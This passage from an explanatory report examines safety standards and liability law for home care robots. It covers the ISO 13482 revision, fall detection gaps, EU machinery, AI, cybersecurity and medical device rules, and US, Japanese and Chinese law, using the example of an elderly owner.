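| Carrying people | Covers person carriers | No requirements for carrying people |
| Wearable robots | Part of the rules for physical assistants | A chapter of their own |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | No separate section | A new section on both |
| Reliability of safety functions | Recommended levels | Requirements in a binding annex |

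For the example household, the section on cybersecurity is probably the most useful addition, because a stranger who gained control of the robot could bypass many of its other safeguards. The draft also has sections on protection against unauthorised use and on robots that take commands from several devices, which both matter if the owner and her daughter each control the robot from a phone.

Designers use another standard, ISO 13855, to decide how far away a sensor must detect someone, based on how fast people approach a machine. A footnote in the draft requires anyone who uses these figures to consider whether they suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children", but leaves the manufacturer to find better ones.

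### What a safe state leaves out

A robot that stands still beside its fallen owner is in what ISO calls a safe state. The revised standard still covers only the hazards that come with using the robot. A company could therefore sell a compliant robot that can't detect falls. If the robot does have fall detection, the standard sets no minimum share of falls it must detect and no deadline for calling for help.

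This gap makes sense because requiring every home robot to rescue people might lead manufacturers to build stronger and more dangerous machines, or to stop selling to frail owners. A narrower rule would avoid this by requiring only companies that advertise protection to state how well it works and where it doesn't. EN 14604 already sets requirements for smoke alarms in homes, and the EN 50134 series covers social alarms such as the owner's pendant. A standard for protective robots could start from these and add a test with varied falls in homes unfamiliar to the robot.

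### Whose behaviour counts as normal?

Besides criticizing the revision's lack of test methods, Jae-Seong Lee objects that it treats safety as a property of the machine alone. Lee, who works at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, made the objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, an interview from May 2026. In his view, the robot changes what the person does, and the person in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. Suppose the owner's robot always stops when she approaches. After a month, she may walk straight at it with a laundry basket without looking where it is. A test with volunteers who had never encountered the robot would miss this, because they would still be careful.

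Lee accepts that ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions, but objects that it has no binding criteria or enforcement for hazards that arise when people and robots interact. He also rejects restricting the robot to tidy rooms and healthy adults as a remedy, since homes normally contain children, pets, clutter and frail people. Someone also has to decide whose way of walking and whose tolerance for risk count as normal. Older adults are the main intended users of care robots, but the working groups behind the standard don't systematically include them.

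The ISO committee is not known to have replied publicly, but it could defend parts of its work. It could argue that its 2024 draft includes a section on verifying autonomous decisions, that the technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 describes tests, and that enforcement is up to governments. It would have a weaker defence on binding criteria, because manufacturers may replace the technical report's tests with others, as BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* explains.

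Lee wants engineers to ask whether the robot stays safe whatever state people are in. Nobody can test every state, but a standard could require trials with people over 80 who have lived with the robot for several weeks, and separate results for people with memory loss. It could still let a manufacturer restrict hazardous tasks, for example by having the robot carry tea only in a lidded mug. But Lee is right to reject restrictions that exclude the people who will live with the robot.

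### Other standards for home robots

Several other standards apply to parts of the robot or to the company that supplies it, though some cover less than their titles suggest. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) presents EN IEC 62849, a new European standard for testing how well household robots perform. ISO 18646-5, a planned standard for legged service robots, covers how well they walk, and ISO states that it is not for verifying safety. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the working draft of ISO 25874, is meant to contain safety requirements common to industrial and service robots.

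| Standard | Scope | Status | Use for the owner's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Published for the US and Canada | A likely basis for safety testing in the US |
| IEC 60335-1 | Household electrical appliances | Published | Electric shock, overheating and fire |
| ISO 31101 | Safety management in organisations that provide services with robots | Published in 2023 | Applies to a care agency that supplies the robot, not to its design |
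| EN 50134 | Social alarm systems | Published | A possible model for emergency calls |
| EN IEC 62849 | Performance of household robots | Published in 2026 | Compares how well robots work |
| ISO 25874 | Safety requirements common to all robots | Working draft in April 2026 | None yet |
| ISO 18646-5 | Walking performance of legged service robots | Final draft in February 2026 | Only if it has legs, and not for safety |
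| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Committee draft; publication planned for about May 2028 | None, even if it balances |

ISO 25785-1 is the first international safety standard specifically for robots that need power to stay upright. ZDNet Korea reports that over 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, on a 36-month schedule that Franklin calls fast. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits ISO 25785-1 to workplaces that keep the public out. For robots elsewhere, including those in homes, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO 13482 mostly assumes a stable base, so no standard fully covers the risk of a two-legged home robot falling over.

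The project's leader, Kevin Reese of the US humanoid maker Agility Robotics, thinks robots should start in industry, where companies can control access and train the workers. The home is "the final destination, not the starting point", according to ZDNet Korea's account of his talk. Agility sells robots to warehouses, so this order suits its business, but his reasoning still holds because nobody can train a toddler to keep away from a robot.

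### The EU's rules for the machine

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. A manufacturer has to assess the risks, meet the Regulation's health and safety requirements, keep a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and then put the CE mark on the product. For most machines it can do this without an outside inspector, so a CE mark doesn't mean that anyone independent has tested the robot.

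As an exception, an independent body must assess a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" if it performs a safety function. The manufacturer may need that assessment if a neural network decides whether the robot must stop for the owner. It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before the robot is sold counts as self-evolving. The manufacturer can avoid the question by using a separate controller with fixed limits on force and speed, which is also a safer design.

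The Regulation also may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A washing machine is a household appliance, but a 30 kg machine with two arms is harder to classify. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has annexes that link it to both the old directive and the new Regulation, so its drafters evidently regard service robots as machinery.

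The 2014 edition is a harmonised standard under the old directive, but a manufacturer needs a new listing for the same legal presumption under the Regulation. In May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to limit their liability by also considering the state of science and technology. For a home robot, that could include published research on brittle bones that no standard mentions yet.

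### Machinery leaves the main AI rules

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk AI systems, and it originally applied them to AI that protects people from machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act where the technical duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer in principle no longer needs a separate AI assessment for a machine that uses such AI. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and also amends the Machinery Regulation.

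One assessment is easier to manage than two, and a home robot's AI and brakes need to work together anyway. But the AI Act requires automatic record-keeping and a design that allows human oversight. If the machinery rules don't require these too, the owner's family may have less information about why the robot did nothing after a fall.

Parts of the AI Act still apply in her home. Its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026 and probably cover the robot's conversations with her. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The second date could matter if the robot is a medical device. Even then, the Commission can in some cases limit the Act where other product rules already impose similar requirements, as the Slovenian regulator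 AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Since August 2025, EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment have required many internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data. The stricter Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report security holes that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, new products must be secure by design, and the manufacturer must normally fix vulnerabilities for at least five years. Someone who buys a robot at 82 would be 87 when that minimum period ends, and perhaps more dependent on the robot.

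### When the robot becomes a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Medical purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease. They also include diagnosing, monitoring, treating and compensating for an injury or disability, but not preventing one. A robot that only keeps its owner from breaking a hip could therefore fall outside the definition, while one that predicts a disease from the way she walks would be a medical device.

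The table applies this to possible functions of her robot. A regulator could decide some of them differently.

| What the manufacturer says the robot does | Medical device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of her tablets at nine | Probably not | It works like an alarm clock |
| Phones her daughter when she is on the floor | Probably not | It raises an alarm without a diagnosis |
| Works out which tablet is due and dispenses it | Probably | It takes part in treatment |
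| Detects an irregular heartbeat | Yes | It monitors or diagnoses a disease |
| Supports her because her legs are weak | Probably | It compensates for a disability, as an ordinary walking frame does |

Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends more on its intended use than on its mechanism. Cyberdyne sells one version of HAL as a medical device for patients and another to care workers who lift people. Regulators infer the intended use from the label, instructions and advertising, so a small disclaimer won't help if an advertisement shows the robot treating someone.

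A medical device needs clinical evidence, and all but the lowest-risk types usually need an assessment by an independent body. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 still excludes medical devices, but it covers robots with several uses if one of them is within its scope. A robot that tidies up and also dispenses tablets would therefore have to meet both the standard and the medical device rules.

This gives companies a reason to describe their products vaguely. A "companion for healthy ageing" may do much the same as a "fall-risk monitor for Parkinson's patients" but needs far less evidence. Similarly, in the US, the Food and Drug Administration regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone.

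### What US law asks for

A product liability litigator writing on Mondaq concludes that the US has no coherent framework for humanoid robots in homes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve ordinary consumer products before they go on sale, and it has no mandatory standard for home robots. Its powers mostly apply after a problem arises. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, must normally report it to the Commission within 24 hours. The Commission can then seek a recall.

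An injured person can also sue, under state laws that differ in detail. The litigator describes three grounds:

- Design defect: the robot was unreasonably dangerous as designed, for example because it could tip over when the grandson pulled its arm.
- Manufacturing defect: her particular robot had a faulty sensor.
- Failure to warn: nobody told her that it can't reliably distinguish a child from an adult.

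A robot that keeps learning complicates the first of these, since its behaviour on the day of the accident may differ from the design the company sold. Her lawyer would need the exact version of the model, the sensor data and the robot's record of its decisions. The robot, its AI model and its motors may also come from different companies, each with an interest in blaming another. The litigator thinks failure to warn is the easiest ground to use now.

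Insurance may not cover all the harm a home robot causes. The owner's home insurance might pay if the robot hurt a visitor, but probably not if it recorded the visitor unlawfully. The manufacturer's policy may not have been written for a product that changes after the sale, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. An injury can also lead to a privacy claim. If the robot scratches a boy's face, his parents' lawyer may discover that it had been collecting his facial measurements. A federal rule requires verifiable parental consent for collecting data online from children under 13, and in Illinois each unlawful collection of biometric data can cost $1,000 to $5,000.

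### Japan and China

Japan was early to certify care robots and has adopted ISO 13482 as the national standard JIS B 8445, which is also voluntary. Under Japan's Product Liability Act, a manufacturer is liable without proof of negligence if a product lacks the safety that people can ordinarily expect. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers and importers to report serious accidents to the government within ten days, but neither law requires a robot to call for help.

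China is considering nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on the plan on 2 December 2026, with a deadline of 9 December. One standard would cover ethics, and others would cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and data, according to N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). The ministry was only asking whether to start writing the standards, although some reports describe them as drafts. Each project has 18 months for drafting, so the texts may not be ready before the middle of 2028.

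Several rules in the ethics proposal would affect the example household. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance and that privacy protections would switch on automatically in private settings. The robot would also have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on, which would help an owner who wakes confused at night more than an announcement at start-up would. Companies would have to limit emotional companionship and let users turn it off with one touch. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) adds that basic companionship should not cost extra.

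Published accounts of the proposal mention no duty to rescue anyone. A rule on confirming contact could even hinder a rescue if it covered help with washing or dressing and the owner was too unwell to answer, so it would need an exception for emergencies. The drafters include the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot. The proposal adopts no international standard, so a manufacturer might have to design for ISO 13482 and the Chinese rules separately.

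These rules would also affect many robots abroad. The ministry counts over 40,000 humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 100,000 for the year. The first-half count is about twice the shipments implied by AgiBot's market share for the same months. The ministry may use a broader definition, or many of the robots may not have shipped yet.

### Who answers for a failed rescue?

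Suppose the owner falls and breaks her wrist. The robot doesn't phone for help, so she lies on the floor until morning and develops pneumonia. In English and American law, a stranger who sees someone on the floor usually has no duty to help. Some countries, such as Germany and France, punish people who fail to give aid in an emergency, but a robot is not a person and can't commit a crime. The legal question is therefore whether the manufacturer, or someone else involved with the robot, had a duty to rescue her.

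The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to covering a robot that fails to protect its owner. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it wasn't careless. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers the safety the public is entitled to expect, given factors such as how the company presented the product and the needs of its intended users. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with the Directive's example of a smoke alarm, the court must also consider its failure to do so.

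A robot sold for folding towels is not meant to call for help, so its failure to do so would probably not be a defect. A robot sold as a guardian for people who fall is much closer to a smoke alarm. Most home robots will be somewhere in between. A court might treat fall detection as a separate function with its own purpose, but none has settled the question yet.

She would still have to show what the failure caused. The robot didn't break her wrist, so the claim would cover only the harm from the long wait. The manufacturer could argue that she would have caught pneumonia anyway. The Directive makes such claims somewhat easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or its effect was likely.

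Stating a failure rate might not protect the manufacturer from liability. If 100,000 owners each fall twice a year and the robot misses 1 fall in 20, as the rewritten promise allows, it misses 10,000 falls a year. At the Cambridge study's rate of 15%, about 1,500 of these falls would leave someone on the floor for an hour or more. The manufacturer could show that the robot performed exactly as described, but each injured owner could reply that it failed her. Courts will have to decide whether she could expect the robot to detect her fall or only to meet the stated failure rate.

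### Does advertising create a duty?

In the US, a specific factual claim such as "calls your family within two minutes of a fall" may be an express warranty, which makes it part of the sale. "Peace of mind for the whole family" is probably just sales talk. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that makes misleading claims or has no reasonable evidence for them. The company may also be liable for negligence. Under a widely followed rule, anyone who undertakes to protect a person must take reasonable care if that person relies on the protection or if carelessness increases the danger. For example, an owner who gave up her emergency pendant because of the robot relied on it.

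US courts have often upheld clauses in alarm contracts that limit the company's liability to a small sum, and a robot's subscription terms may contain a similar clause. The EU's Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability for injuries. A manufacturer can still influence what people expect by describing the robot honestly, but a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

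Specific promises therefore expose a company to more legal claims than vague ones, and its lawyers may advise it to promise nothing. This is bad for families, who need to know that the robot doesn't cover the bathroom. A law could remove the incentive to be vague by requiring any company that advertises protection to publish the operating conditions and the tested failure rate.

Others may share responsibility. If a remote operator sees the owner fall and ends the session, the operator's employer could be liable for negligence, as could a monitoring centre that receives the alert and ignores it. The owner's daughter doesn't normally take over the manufacturer's duty by installing the app, but she could face questions about her own responsibility if she had agreed to provide care and then switched off the alerts without telling anyone.

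### Taking the example robot to market

Suppose a Californian company starts selling the robot in the EU and the US in March 2027. The robot has wheels, fetches things, reminds its owner to take her tablets, and makes a phone call if she falls. It doesn't dispense medicine, and the company tells customers not to lean on it. The table is based on the assumption that the EU treats the robot as machinery.

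| Step | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Risk assessment, technical file, declaration and CE mark | No federal approval; a retailer or insurer may ask for tests to UL 3300 |
| Learned controller | Independent assessment if a self-evolving system performs a safety function | No equivalent federal requirement |
| Cybersecurity | Radio equipment rules and reporting of exploited security holes; the full Cyber Resilience Act for robots sold from 11 December 2027 | No general federal rule for consumer products; some states, such as California, require reasonable security |
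| Personal data | The General Data Protection Regulation | State privacy laws, and the federal rule for children under 13 |
| After a serious accident | The company must inform the authorities and correct the danger | The company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours |
| If the robot injures her | Liability for a defect without proof of negligence | A claim under state law for a defect or failure to warn |
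| If it fails to phone | Possible liability, especially if the company sold it for protection | A claim based on a warranty, a defect or an undertaking to protect her |

The company also needs a business in the EU responsible for compliance, usually an importer or authorised representative. If she can't sue the manufacturer in practice, she may be able to claim from that business. If she lives in England, she would rely on the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* instead, which also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence.

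None of these steps requires the company to stage 59 falls or to tell the owner's family how many the robot missed. Before the sale, the EU requires much more evidence than the US that the robot won't hurt her. Both mostly leave it to courts to decide, after something has gone wrong, whether the robot protected her as it should have.

A software update can change which legal requirements apply to the robot. Suppose that in 2028 the company adds a function that lets the robot decide which tablet is due and hand it to its owner. The robot would then probably be a medical device, and the company would need new evidence and perhaps an independent assessment before releasing the update in the EU. It might also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028. The robot would look the same, so the owner's family should read what an update adds before they accept it.
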